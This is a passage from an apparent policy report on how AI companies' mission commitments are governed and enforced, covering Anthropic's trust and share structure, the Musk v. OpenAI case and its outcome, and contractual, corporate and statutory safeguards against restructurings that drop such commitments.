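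The trust's directors could also dismiss the chief executive by four votes to three, even if he kept his board seat. That would be the trust's strongest power over the founders. But OpenAI's staff reversed such a dismissal in 2023 by threatening to leave. Anthropic's employees could make a similar threat, even though Class E gives them some formal votes.

A hostile bidder could not take control of the company by buying shares on the market. Even with every Class A share, it would have 49.9% of the general votes and could not elect any director against the founders' wishes. It would need a merger, which the founders can block with their majority of the votes. The trust's four directors can also block a merger if they vote together, and as directors of a public benefit corporation they do not have to accept the highest price.

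The trust is more vulnerable if the founders want to sell. The three directors the founders elect could approve a merger if one of the trust's four directors voted with them. The trust could remove a director who was about to do so, but only if it learned of the plan in time. The charter that AI Lab Watch obtained in 2024 required five calendar days' notice before the company sold or transferred stock with half the voting power. OpenAI, by contrast, must give California 21 days' notice of a change of control.

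A merger could also replace the charter and the Class T share. Without a statutory class vote on mergers, the trust would have to rely on the directors it elects and on any protection in Anthropic's documents, such as an approval right like the one OpenAI's nonprofit has.

The Class F share lapses once the LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. Until then, it keeps its full 50.1% of the general votes. If four founders left and the LLC still decided by majority, two of the remaining three could control those votes. If a fifth left, the share would lapse after 90 days.

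It is unclear whether a founder who stops working at Anthropic must also leave the LLC. If founders can stay, former managers could keep choosing three directors for decades. They might still protect the mission well, but they would no longer have the close knowledge of the company that is supposed to justify their control.

Once Class F is gone, Class A shareholders control the general votes, including the election of three directors. The trust still elects the other four, because its share does not expire. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic then. He describes it as "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", and the current trustees' backgrounds partly support that description. According to Lichtenberg, the trustees are Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the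 Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Shah is the only one left of the original five, and the fifth seat was empty in October.

The board would also become staggered, with directors serving three-year terms in three groups and one group up for election each year. A board of seven might divide into groups of two, two and three. This would add little protection against a takeover while the trust kept its Class T share, since the trust would choose most of the directors anyway. If that share were eliminated, a bidder with enough votes might have to win two annual elections to control the board. KSL reports that Anthropic has planned for the possibility that someone not committed to its mission obtains the Class T share. The directors would still have to follow the provisions on Anthropic's public benefit purpose, but the new holder could choose directors who interpreted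 them loosely.

### Should insiders be able to restrain the trust?

The first argument for founder and employee checks is that the trust has so few members. Three of five trustees could presumably outvote the others and change the direction of a company that more than a million investors may own. Trustees choose their own successors without an outside vote, so a run of poor appointments could continue for years. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

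Trustees could also come under the influence of a government, a donor or a rival company. Owning no shares removes one temptation, but flattery, political pressure or the prospect of a future job could still sway them. Employees who build the models might be the first to notice that a new director did not understand the risks or wanted to use the technology for something dangerous. A formal vote also seems a better way for staff to object than threatening to leave together for a competitor.

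The argument against this check is that it would give influence over the trust to the people the trust is supposed to restrain. If the trustees thought the founders were moving too fast, the founders would have a strong reason to support a vote against the trustees' nominee. Employees could vote independently, but many own stock that would lose value if a release were delayed, and their managers may have strong opinions about the result. The founders also helped choose the first trustees, and Anthropic's leaders must still be consulted about new ones, which makes an additional check harder to justify.

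Which argument is better depends on whether the trust is more likely to do too much or too little. So far the public evidence gives little reason to fear an overactive trust. It took years to elect a majority of the board and left one of its seats empty shortly before the largest change in the company's governance. There is no public sign that it has removed a director or forced the company to delay a model. The insiders' checks therefore guard against a danger that has not appeared, and they somewhat weaken a trust that has been slow to use its power.

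A narrower employee vote could deal with the most serious risks on both sides. Employees could reject a nominee once, with published reasons, and the trust could then appoint somebody else without another vote. The trustees would have a chance to correct a bad choice, and the founders could not use repeated votes to keep the seat empty.

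## Who has the right to enforce a commitment

If Anthropic's trustees never used their power over the board, hardly anyone could sue them. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, the large shareholders who can enforce the trust agreement would presumably not sue trustees for allowing an unsafe but profitable strategy. Almost everyone else lacks standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim to court.

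Standing depends on the plaintiff's connection to the claim, not on how serious the breach is. A US federal court normally requires a concrete injury that the court can remedy. The law behind the claim may further limit who can sue, for example to shareholders. A judge who finds no standing dismisses the case without deciding whether the company broke its promise.

### The possible enforcers

| Who | What they can demand | What they must prove | Main cost or obstacle | Can a restructuring remove the right? |
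|---|---|---|---|---|
| State attorney general | That a charity's directors serve its purpose, and the return of misused assets | Neglect or misuse of the purpose | Limited staff and political will | No, but it can move the business beyond the charity's direct control |
| Donor | That a charity uses a gift on the agreed terms | A gift for a specific purpose, in a state that lets donors sue | Years of litigation and short time limits | Not directly, but the first step may start the clock |
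| PBC shareholder | That directors balance the required interests | Enough shares, and a decision that was uninformed, conflicted or indefensible | Any damages usually go to the company | Yes, by ending PBC status or through a merger |
| Contract partner | Performance or damages | A breach, and a loss if it wants damages | Legal fees and a quarrel with a supplier | Sometimes, if the business moves and the contract does not |
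| Consumer-protection regulator | An end to deception, often under a long-lasting order | A misleading statement that matters to consumers | The agency's other priorities | Often not, for promises about data |
| Securities regulator | Accurate disclosure, and penalties | A misleading statement that matters to investors | The agency's other priorities | Not for past statements |
| Employee | Pay, reinstatement or protection from retaliation | A breach of contract or a legally protected report | Risk to a career | Partly, because a new employer may offer different terms |
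| Member of the public | Usually only compensation for a personal injury | That injury, and who caused it | Fees that may exceed the claim | There is usually no right to remove |

State attorneys general have the broadest power over a charity because they can sue without having suffered a loss themselves. A restructuring cannot take that power away, but it can narrow what it covers. Since OpenAI's recapitalisation, for example, an attorney general who sued the nonprofit's directors could challenge fewer of their decisions.

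Tallarita, a corporate law scholar, wrote after Elon Musk first sued OpenAI that attorneys general are "too busy and understaffed" to police nonprofits. This is probably true in general, although OpenAI was prominent enough for two of them to intervene.

**Shareholders of a PBC.** In Delaware, shareholders can sue over the balancing duty only if they together own at least 2% of the outstanding shares. If the company is listed on a national exchange, they need either 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less.

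At the roughly $500 billion valuation implied by OpenAI's recapitalisation, 2% of the company was worth $10 billion. The nonprofit and Microsoft easily met that threshold, but an ordinary employee could not. At Anthropic's offering price of $83, about 24,100 shares are worth $2 million, which many investment funds can afford. Anthropic's public offering therefore created many potential plaintiffs but gave them almost no voting influence.

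Those plaintiffs could not win much. A court might order the directors to weigh the public benefit properly, or block a deal they had approved without doing so. Damages are less likely. Shareholders would usually have to sue on the company's behalf, so any damages would go to the company. Delaware charters also commonly excuse directors from paying for mere carelessness. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reports very little public litigation over directors' duties to a company's purpose.

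The right disappears if shareholders vote to end PBC status, and a merger that takes away a shareholder's stock generally ends any suit the shareholder was bringing on the company's behalf.

The FTC can challenge a misleading statement to consumers without proving that the company intended to mislead them. The SEC can challenge misleading statements to investors. If a prospectus described a safety committee that had stopped meeting, the SEC could seek penalties, and investors who lost money might sue. But securities law does not stop a listed company from closing the committee and telling investors it has done so.

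Employees can enforce their own contracts, and whistleblower laws protect some of them from retaliation. California's frontier AI law, for example, protects staff who work on critical safety risks when they report a serious danger to the authorities. These laws protect employees' jobs but do not let employees enforce the company's mission. Members of the public have fewer rights still, and under California's unfair-competition law a private person can generally sue only after losing money or property.

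### Musk's suit against OpenAI

Musk co-founded OpenAI, gave it about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, and left its board in February 2018. He sued in a California state court in February 2024, withdrew that case and filed a new one in federal court in August. He mainly claimed that his donations had created a charitable trust and that OpenAI had broken the trust's terms by becoming a closed, profit-making business. OpenAI (2025) replied that he had no standing and that no such trust existed.

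Delaware, where OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated, does not let donors sue to enforce directors' duties. In January 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers nevertheless let Musk proceed under California law because OpenAI had gathered its charitable assets in California and mainly operated there. Her ruling, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw), sent the case to trial.

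Until 1964, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. The state's supreme court then allowed suits by people with a "sufficient special interest", such as a charity's trustees. In a later case, a California court let a donor sue over a professorship in heart and chest surgery that the donor had funded at UCLA. The university had not hired anyone qualified to fill it. Gonzalez Rogers relied on this case and on a modern summary of trust law under which the person who creates a charitable trust may enforce it.

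She also rejected OpenAI's argument that Musk had given up any legal interest in the money he gave through donor-advised funds. Much of his money had gone through these accounts, whose sponsors legally own the money and make grants that the donor recommends. The argument would have ruled out many large donors, and the judge said that accepting it would make a large share of charitable trusts much harder to enforce.

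Musk still had to prove that there was a trust. A gift for a charity's general purposes does not create one, but a gift for a specific purpose can. Musk testified that he gave on the terms that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit and be open source. In March 2025 Gonzalez Rogers had called the question "a toss-up" and refused to block the restructuring before trial, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. But Fortune (2025) reported that she strongly indicated she would be inclined to block it if a trust existed.

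Days before the trial began in April 2026, Musk dropped his fraud claims, as Mekelburg and Burnson (2026), in *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*, reported. Three claims remained:

- **Breach of charitable trust**, against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman.
- **Unjust enrichment**, against the same defendants, for benefits that Musk said they had unfairly kept.
- **Aiding and abetting the breach**, against Microsoft.

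Musk wanted about $134 billion and an order against the for-profit conversion, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*.

On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony and less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but the judge accepted its finding the same day (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). She dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. On the verdict form, jurors answered only the questions about time limits (The Decoder, 2026).

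The charitable-trust claim had a three-year limit. Musk filed in August 2024, so the claim was late if he knew, or should have known, of the breach before August 2021. OpenAI had plenty of evidence that he did. Altman sent Musk the terms of the new for-profit company in August 2018, and OpenAI announced the company in March 2019. In September 2020, Musk wrote that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

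Musk replied that OpenAI had changed gradually and that he understood how much only in 2023, when Microsoft invested another $10 billion. He said the earlier announcements had left out important facts. The profit cap was above $250 billion, and OpenAI had moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property out of the nonprofit. There is no evidence that Altman told him either fact. The argument was reasonable, and the judge had thought it strong enough for a trial, but the jury did not accept it.

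Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. There is no public sign of a ruling. According to Fortune (2026), Gonzalez Rogers suggested that the appeal could be difficult to win, and appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact. The use of an advisory jury, which is unusual, may also matter. Shari Diamond, a law professor quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026), notes that an advisory verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court, so the appeal would concern the judge's own decision.

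### What founders and donors can take from the case

Co-founding OpenAI did not give Musk the right to sue. The judge wrote that, because Musk had left years earlier, any standing had to come from an interest in OpenAI's assets. A co-founder who had contributed only work and ideas would have had a much weaker case for standing. The January ruling is encouraging for donors, but it comes from a trial judge, so other courts do not have to follow it.

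The time limit for suing creates a harder problem, because good evidence may arrive only after the limit has passed. A donor who sued in 2019, when the nonprofit still ran the business, would have struggled to show that OpenAI had broken a commitment. By 2023 the evidence was much better, but Musk's time to sue had run out. A company that restructures in small steps may therefore be safe from a successful donor lawsuit at every stage, even if it didn't plan this. California gives its attorney general ten years to bring similar claims, but that helps only if the attorney general wants to sue.

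The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* calls the verdict "a statement about timing, not purpose". The verdict does not settle whether Musk's gifts created a trust, whether OpenAI broke one, or whether a later step, such as the 2025 recapitalisation, could give another donor a new three-year period in which to sue.

Two other questions about donors remain open. One is whether OpenAI "solicited" Musk's gifts. His lawyers argued that this would give him a separate right to sue under a statute, according to MLex's *Musk, OpenAI file trial briefs on key charitable trust dispute* (2026). The other is what a court should do when a donor objects to a restructuring that the attorneys general have accepted. Musk originally argued that OpenAI lacked their approval, as OpenAI (2026) reminded the court a few weeks before the trial, but by then both states had agreed not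 to object.

### Amoral drift

A lawsuit needs an act to challenge, and a company can lose its mission without any single act that looks like a betrayal. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales called one version of this process "amoral drift" in a 2017 paper, *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*. They had public companies in mind, and their argument has five steps:

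1. Shareholders care about the harm a company does, but mainly when they feel responsible for it.
2. In a company with many shareholders, one person's decision to sell almost never determines the outcome, so nobody feels responsible.
3. A bidder who plans to make more money by causing harm can offer a higher price, and the shareholders sell.
4. Directors who want to keep control adopt the harmful strategy first, so that no bidder can outdo them.
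5. Many directors also believe that the law obliges them to maximise shareholder value, so they do the same when there is no bidder.

Suppose a company has a million shareholders with one share each, and every one of them would give up $10 to prevent a certain harm. A bidder who intends to cause that harm offers $5 a share above the market price. A sole owner with these values would refuse. But each shareholder can reason that refusing would cost them $5 and prevent nothing, so they all sell, and the company causes the harm they all wanted to prevent.

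This argument fits AI companies poorly while they are private, because they have few scattered shareholders and no hostile bidders. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* therefore replaces the shareholders in the argument with superstakeholders, such as OpenAI's staff and Microsoft. An AI start-up needs scarce researchers and enormous computing power, and it pays for them partly in equity because it cannot pay entirely in cash. Researchers with valuable stock gain from risk and growth, whereas on salary alone they might prefer a cautious, stable employer. Researchers and suppliers can also cripple the company by leaving, which an ordinary shareholder cannot do. OpenAI and Anthropic designed their structures mainly to restrain shareholders.

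OpenAI's reversal in November 2023 supports this version better than the original. The nonprofit's directors did not answer to shareholders and had no duty to raise profits, and there was no takeover bid or shareholder vote. The board gave way to OpenAI's staff and to Microsoft, which had offered all the staff jobs. Altman had said that summer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers. The staff also had a lot to lose. During the crisis, outside investors were pulling out of deals to buy employees' shares. When a sale went ahead in February 2024, it valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier.

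But staff may have had other reasons to support Altman. They may have trusted him more than a board that had surprised them, or thought that without him OpenAI would collapse and its mission would fail. The chapter presents its explanation only as speculation. If employees with little or no equity signed the threat to leave as readily as those with millions at stake, money would be a weaker explanation.

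Altman's dismissal was also reversed too quickly to count as drift by itself. The records from Musk's case are better evidence of a gradual change. In February 2022, 21 months before the dismissal, Altman shared restructuring plans with Microsoft that aimed in part to remove the nonprofit "from formal control". The attempt to dismiss him therefore came during a longer process.

The same records weaken the idea that nobody intended the change. In late 2017 Brockman wrote privately that "it would be nice to be making the billions" and that the founders might "flip to a for profit". He also worried about being dishonest with Musk, so the notes show mixed motives more than a settled plan. Market pressure probably explains why OpenAI needed so much capital, but it doesn't fully explain how its leaders chose to respond.

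### Too few enforcers, or too many rivals?

Tallarita argues that protecting a board from investors is not enough, because somebody must also be able to hold it to its mission. A detailed contract cannot do this, since nobody can specify in advance whom to hire or how to balance safety against revenue. He concludes that AI companies should give outsiders "actionable powers and strong incentives" to enforce the mission.

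A competitor may have the strongest incentive of any outsider to enforce a commitment. Musk runs xAI, and in February 2025 he led a group that offered $97.4 billion for control of OpenAI. OpenAI called his lawsuit part of an "ongoing pattern of harassment", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. xAI also sued OpenAI over trade secrets. South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that a judge dismissed that case in June 2026 because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to steal the secrets.

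A rival can be right about a broken promise, even when there are good reasons like these for suspicion. Musk's suit made public the private notes, the size of the profit cap and the transfer of the nonprofit's assets, none of which the attorneys general had published. Even his bid may have helped the charity, because it gave the public a price to compare with what the nonprofit received for its interests.

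Courts can also block many opportunistic suits. When California's supreme court widened standing in 1964, it still wanted to protect charities from harassment by the general public. Musk could bring the charitable-trust claim because he was a donor, but xAI could not have brought it merely as a competitor. OpenAI also raised a defence of "unclean hands", under which a plaintiff's own misconduct can bar a claim. It accused Musk of trying to hire away its staff for a rival business, but the jurors never reached the question, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

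The shortage of people who can enforce a commitment seems a more serious problem than lawsuits by rivals. Those lawsuits are mainly a risk because they are expensive and cause delay, and OpenAI did have to defend the federal case for 21 months. But Musk could sue only because he had given a lot of money on terms that might have created a trust, and he could afford the lawyers. A safety researcher who saw OpenAI neglect its mission would know far more than Musk about the neglect but would have no standing to enforce the mission.

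## Safeguards proposed to make commitments last

A right to sue is of little use if a restructuring has already ended the commitment. Lawyers, researchers and legislators have therefore suggested ways to make commitments survive a new owner. Some proposals rely on contracts, some on a company's shares and charter, and others on public law.

The evidence that such safeguards work is thin. *Beyond Statements* (Menter, 2026) contrasts public pledges with commitments written into a company's charter. Large American companies pledged nearly $50 billion to racial equity in 2020, and by 2024 several of the best known were retreating from their commitments. Kickstarter, a crowdfunding company, wrote a public benefit into its charter in 2015 and has kept it for a decade, but its owners may have kept it because they liked it, not because the charter bound them. The online marketplace Etsy stopped pursuing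 public benefit status under pressure from investors, according to *Shared Code*, the Collective Intelligence Project's proposals for governing AI companies.

### Contracts that follow the business

A **successor clause** extends a contract to whoever takes over a party's business, usually by making it binding on each side's "successors and assigns". This works in a merger, where the surviving company takes on the old company's duties anyway. It does much less when the business is transferred as assets, because a contract cannot bind a company that never agreed to it.

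A better clause restrains the original party. In the earlier example, Tarn would promise the hospital not to transfer its business to anyone, including its parent Greyfell, until the recipient had signed the same contract. The hospital could ask a court to stop a transfer that would break this promise. After the transfer, it could only claim damages, and Tarn might have no assets left to pay them. Having Greyfell sign at the start, as a party or as a guarantor of Tarn's promises, would be safer still.

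A **change-of-control clause** lets the other party leave the contract, or refuse consent, when someone new gains the power to choose a company's directors. It suits a sale to an outsider, but it would not have applied when the Streams team moved from DeepMind to Google, because Alphabet controlled both companies before and after. The right to leave also gives little leverage to a hospital that depends on the service. The right to refuse consent is stronger, but many contracts forbid unreasonable refusal, so a court may have to decide whether distrust of the new owner is a good enough reason.

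A **duty to return or delete data** can take effect when the company changes owner as well as when the contract ends. The duty is easy to apply to records, but a model trained on them may retain information from them after the company deletes the files. The clause should therefore cover those models, and the hospital needs a right to inspect. Bankruptcy is a further difficulty because, in the United States, a bankrupt company can usually reject a contract that both sides are still performing, and a clause that ends a contract because of the bankruptcy generally has no effect.

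**Penalties** give a company a financial reason to keep its word. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) suggest them for companies that ignore an outside board's binding decisions, but concede that the board still could not force a company to comply. American and English courts also refuse to enforce penalties that are out of proportion to the interest they protect. The party owed a penalty may also choose not to claim it. A hospital, for example, may overlook a breach to stay on good terms with its supplier. Making the money payable to a third party, such as a patients' charity, would give that party good reason to claim, provided that the contract lets it sue.

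Sellers can also protect a commitment by accepting a lower price from a buyer who promises to keep it. Menter reports that Beatrice Dixon agreed to sell the Honey Pot Company for $380 million instead of $450 million, about 16% less, because the buyer had committed to preserving the company's values. Few investors would make that trade, although the directors of a public benefit corporation may choose such a buyer.

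### A clause for a review panel

DeepMind Health's panel closed because no contract required anyone to keep it. An agreement in plain words could have been quite short:

1. This agreement is between DeepMind, its parent Alphabet and the Panel, which is a separate nonprofit company.
2. It covers all health software and research that uses British patients' records, whichever company in the group does the work.
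3. DeepMind and Alphabet will not move this work, the records or most of the team to another company until that company has signed this agreement.
4. They will give the Panel 60 days' notice of any such move, and the Panel may publish its opinion.
5. After a move, the Panel keeps its members, budget, access to information and right to publish. It chooses its own new members. Nobody may close it or reduce its powers unless two-thirds of its members and a majority of the hospitals agree.
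6. Alphabet will keep three years of the Panel's budget on deposit with an independent agent. If any company breaks point 3 or 5, the agent will pay the deposit to the Panel, which must use it to continue its reviews.
7. The Panel and each hospital may enforce this agreement in court.

Point 3 would have required Google's health business to sign the agreement before taking on the Streams team in 2019. Point 2 would also have covered the research that stayed at DeepMind. The agreement attaches the panel to the work rather than to a company, so Google could not have argued that the panel suited only a British entity.

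The deposit would have been small, at roughly £315,000, which is three years of the panel's budget and its members' pay at about £105,000 a year.

The agreement could still fail. A court might award damages instead of ordering Google to keep answering the reviewers' questions, and the panel could do little with money but no information. The later failure of DeepMind's talks about greater autonomy suggests that Alphabet might also have refused to sign. But a refusal in 2016 would have given the hospitals reason to doubt that the panel would last before they handed over more records.

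### Shares, charters and outside overseers

A **golden share** is a single share that lets its holder veto certain decisions. The Collective Intelligence Project suggests that an outside organisation hold one in an AI company, so that it could "pull the emergency brake" if the company violated its mission in specified ways. Governments already use such shares. For example, the US government took one in U.S. Steel in 2025 as a condition of approving Nippon Steel's purchase of the company. If a purpose trust holds the share, nobody would profit from selling it.

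OpenAI's Class N shares combine vetoes of this kind with the power to choose directors, while Anthropic's Class T share mainly concerns directors. A veto is simpler to use because its holder only has to refuse a decision, not find a better director. But it covers only the decisions on its list. For the veto to survive a restructuring, that list would need to include mergers, transfers of the business, exclusive licences and the creation of any share with competing powers.

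The Collective Intelligence Project also describes a stronger version, in which a perpetual purpose trust becomes the company's parent, as happened at the clothing company Patagonia. Nobody can then buy the company unless the trustees sell. But a company owned this way usually needs positive cash flow before it can borrow or sell equity, and most leading AI developers spend more than they earn. If a company waits until it is profitable, powerful investors may by then oppose the change. The Democracy Collaborative's *To Be or Not to Be a Nonprofit?* proposed that OpenAI take the less drastic step of creating a separate class of "mission shares" within its public benefit corporation.

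An **outsider's right to consent to charter changes** is narrower than a golden share. In Delaware, the outsider normally needs a share to have this right, because boards and shareholders vote on charters. The right protects a panel or purpose written into the charter, but a company can often get around it without amending the charter. Greyfell, for example, could move Tarn's business elsewhere.

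**Rising vote thresholds**, which Anthropic used for changes to its trust, do not depend on an outsider. They make it harder for scattered investors to remove a rule, but they also make a bad rule just as hard to fix. Shareholders can block a change with just over 25% of the votes when the threshold is 75%, and with just over 15% when it is 85%.

**An overseer with its own funds and legal identity** is harder for a company to close than a panel it runs itself. Schuett and colleagues' main example is Meta's Oversight Board, which can overturn decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. Meta pays several years of funding in advance into a purpose trust, which funds a separate company that contracts with the board's members. When the paper appeared, the board had 22 members and a budget of $20 million a year.

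Schuett and colleagues think such a board should choose its own future members. They would allow a member to be removed only by a special majority and for a special reason, never for how the member decided a case. DeepMind's reviewers had none of these protections after their terms changed in 2017. Meta's structure also has weaknesses, since Meta appoints the trustees and can decline to provide more money when the current funding runs out. Schuett and colleagues also expect few companies to accept an overseer that really limits their power.

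Even a board that survives may not have much influence. Axon, which makes Tasers and other police technology, had not restructured and still had an ethics board of eleven outsiders in 2022, when it announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. Nine of them resigned. Axon later set up a council that gives feedback on a limited number of products.

French law requires a company that adopts the legal form of *société à mission* to have a committee that monitors whether it pursues its purpose beyond profit (Levillain, 2024, *Toward “Generative” Corporate Governance for Responsible Innovation*). The company cannot close the committee and keep the status, but it could presumably give up both, as xAI gave up its public benefit status and the annual report that came with it.

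**Publication of governing documents** is the least burdensome safeguard. Tallarita wants AI companies to disclose about as much as listed companies do, including their charters and bylaws, ownership, executive pay, major contracts and dealings with related parties. With such disclosure, outsiders would not have had to guess about Anthropic's trust for years. But publication prevents nothing by itself, and it works only if somebody reads the documents. xAI's change of status was in Nevada's public records for about a year before the press noticed, so a duty to announce such a change would have been more useful than a filing.

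### Conditions and notice

A competition authority can demand promises that a company would not volunteer, because it can block the deal if the company refuses. A **monitoring trustee** then checks whether the company keeps them. In the EU, the company usually proposes and pays the trustee, but the Commission must approve the choice and receives the trustee's reports. This makes the trustee more independent than it might seem, given who pays it. Google's commitments in the Fitbit deal show how much access a trustee can get.

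Competition authorities can impose conditions only when there is a deal to review. Moving a business within a group is not normally a merger under competition law, so no authority could have attached conditions when Streams went to Google. A charter amendment does not qualify either. When an authority has jurisdiction, it must tie its conditions to competition, and the conditions may expire. The UK's review of Inflection suggests that hiring most of a company's staff can count as a merger, but the review led to no conditions.

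**Notice to a public authority**, such as OpenAI's 21 days' notice to California, covers more kinds of restructuring. A broader New York rule, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large AI developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and to renew it every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes.

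A privately held developer must list everyone who owns 5% or more, or did in the previous five years. The threshold for a listed company is 50%, so Anthropic's list could be empty. Its founders' Class F share carries 50.1% of the general vote but no claim on profits, and it is unclear whether that counts as a 50% "interest". The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. The section does not let the state's regulator block the transfer.

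Outside overseers can also change owners, so an authority may need to monitor them too. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a US House bill that Congress has not passed, would license organisations to assess the largest developers. Under its July text, an assessor would lose its licence if a material change compromised its independence from the AI industry, so an AI company could not buy its own assessor and keep using it. Large developers would also need a yearly audit by an auditor with no financial interest in them.

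### Duties that attach to the activity

Lawmakers can also impose a duty on anyone who carries out a particular activity, such as training a powerful model. California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act both take roughly this approach. Neither clearly covers a company that buys a finished model.

California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. A developer is "large", and has more duties, if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Counting an affiliate's revenue does not make the affiliate a developer.

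Suppose Tarn has trained such a model. If Greyfell sells its shares in Tarn, nothing changes, because Tarn is still the company that trained the model. If Tarn merges into Greyfell, its existing duties should pass to Greyfell under ordinary merger law.

How the law would apply is much less certain if Tarn transfers only the model to Greyfell. Greyfell would own a frontier model without having trained one, and Tarn would still be a frontier developer but have no model to run. The law's definitions and its rules on safety frameworks and incident reports do not mention successors.

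Fine-tuning, meaning further training of an existing model, might bring Greyfell within the law, because fine-tuning and the original training both count towards the 10<sup>26</sup> operations. But the definition of a developer also refers to the computing power that "the person has used", and Greyfell might have used very little. The law would cover Greyfell once it trained a frontier model of its own, which a company that had taken over the whole team would probably do soon. It would still not cover a buyer that only sold access to the old model.

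Under the first version of New York's frontier AI law, the *Responsible AI safety and education act*, or RAISE Act (New York State Senate, 2025), a person who received full intellectual property rights in a frontier model became its "large developer" and took on the duties of one. The rule applied only if the seller kept no rights, so it would not have covered a deal like Inflection's, in which the seller licensed its models but still owned them.

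New York replaced that text in March 2026. The new version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses California's definition and has no transfer rule, so although the state will learn when a model changes hands, its law does not make clear what the new owner must do. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that the state's financial regulator has broad power to make rules under the act, which California's agency lacks. The regulator could at least require a buyer to report its plans, but it probably could not make the buyer a "developer", since the statute defines that term.

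Both states let a company rewrite its own safety framework. The company must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, and must follow whichever version is in force. A new owner could therefore replace a strict framework with a weak one, as long as the weak one covered the required subjects. The original New York law prohibited the release of a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". A company could not have removed that rule by editing its framework, but the 2026 amendment deleted it.

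Penalties are low for companies of this size. According to Cooley, California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of the revenue a developer must exceed to count as large. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The laws still make it harder to weaken a framework quietly, and both prohibit materially false statements about whether a company is following it.

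The EU's AI Act places its duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. These guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that they may also change.

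If Greyfell took over Tarn's model and sold it under the Greyfell name, Greyfell would probably be the provider, because its own group had developed the model. An unrelated buyer could argue that it had neither developed nor commissioned the model. The guidelines treat a company that modifies somebody else's model as a provider mainly when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, so light fine-tuning would not settle whether the buyer is a provider. The gap is still narrower than California's, because the definition depends partly on who sells the model and under what name.

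European duties are also harder for a company to rewrite. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", and any changes they make to their own frameworks must still satisfy that duty. How much protection this gives depends on how strictly the Commission interprets "systemic risks", which is a rather vague phrase.

Laws can change too. Cooley reported in March 2026 that the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws. If Congress did so, the duties imposed by California and New York could end for every developer, even without any restructuring. Legal definitions also go out of date, because a developer that achieves the same capabilities with less computing power can fall below the threshold. The California Department of Technology is collecting views on the definitions and must make its first recommendations by January 2027.

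### The safeguards compared

In the table, "holds" means that a well-drafted version of the safeguard should still work against an owner who wants to drop the commitment. "Untested" means that the legal position is uncertain and there is no good example to go by. The rating for published documents is about whether outsiders would learn of the change, and the rating for merger conditions is about whether an authority could impose them.

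| Safeguard | Transfer to the parent | Sale of shares | Merger | Charter amendment | Sale in insolvency | Staff hired away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successor clause that the parent has signed | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| Consent or exit right on a change of control | Fails | Holds | Holds if an outsider takes over | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Duty to return or delete data | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds | Untested | Holds for old data |
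| Deposit payable to a third party | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds | Untested | Fails |
| Golden share with a full list of vetoes | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| Outsider's consent to charter changes | Fails | Holds | Holds only if it covers mergers | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| Rising vote thresholds | Fails | Fails if the buyer has enough votes | Holds only if they cover mergers | Holds unless one group has enough votes | Fails | Fails |
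| Separate overseer with funds paid in advance | Untested | Holds | Holds | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| Published governing documents | Fails | Fails | Holds | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Merger conditions with a monitoring trustee | Fails | Holds | Holds between separate groups | Fails | Holds | Untested |
| Notice to a public authority | Holds in New York if the model changes owner | Holds | Holds | Holds for listed changes | Untested | Fails |
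| Duties attached to training a model | Untested | Holds | Holds | Holds | Untested | Holds once the new employer trains one |

Most of these marks are based on the wording of the rules, since few of the safeguards have faced an owner determined to remove them. The successor clause and the golden share protect against the same four restructurings, but a company serious about its commitments would use both, because different parties enforce them. A hospital can enforce its contract even if the trust that holds the golden share has lost interest, and the trust can veto a merger that the hospital never hears about.

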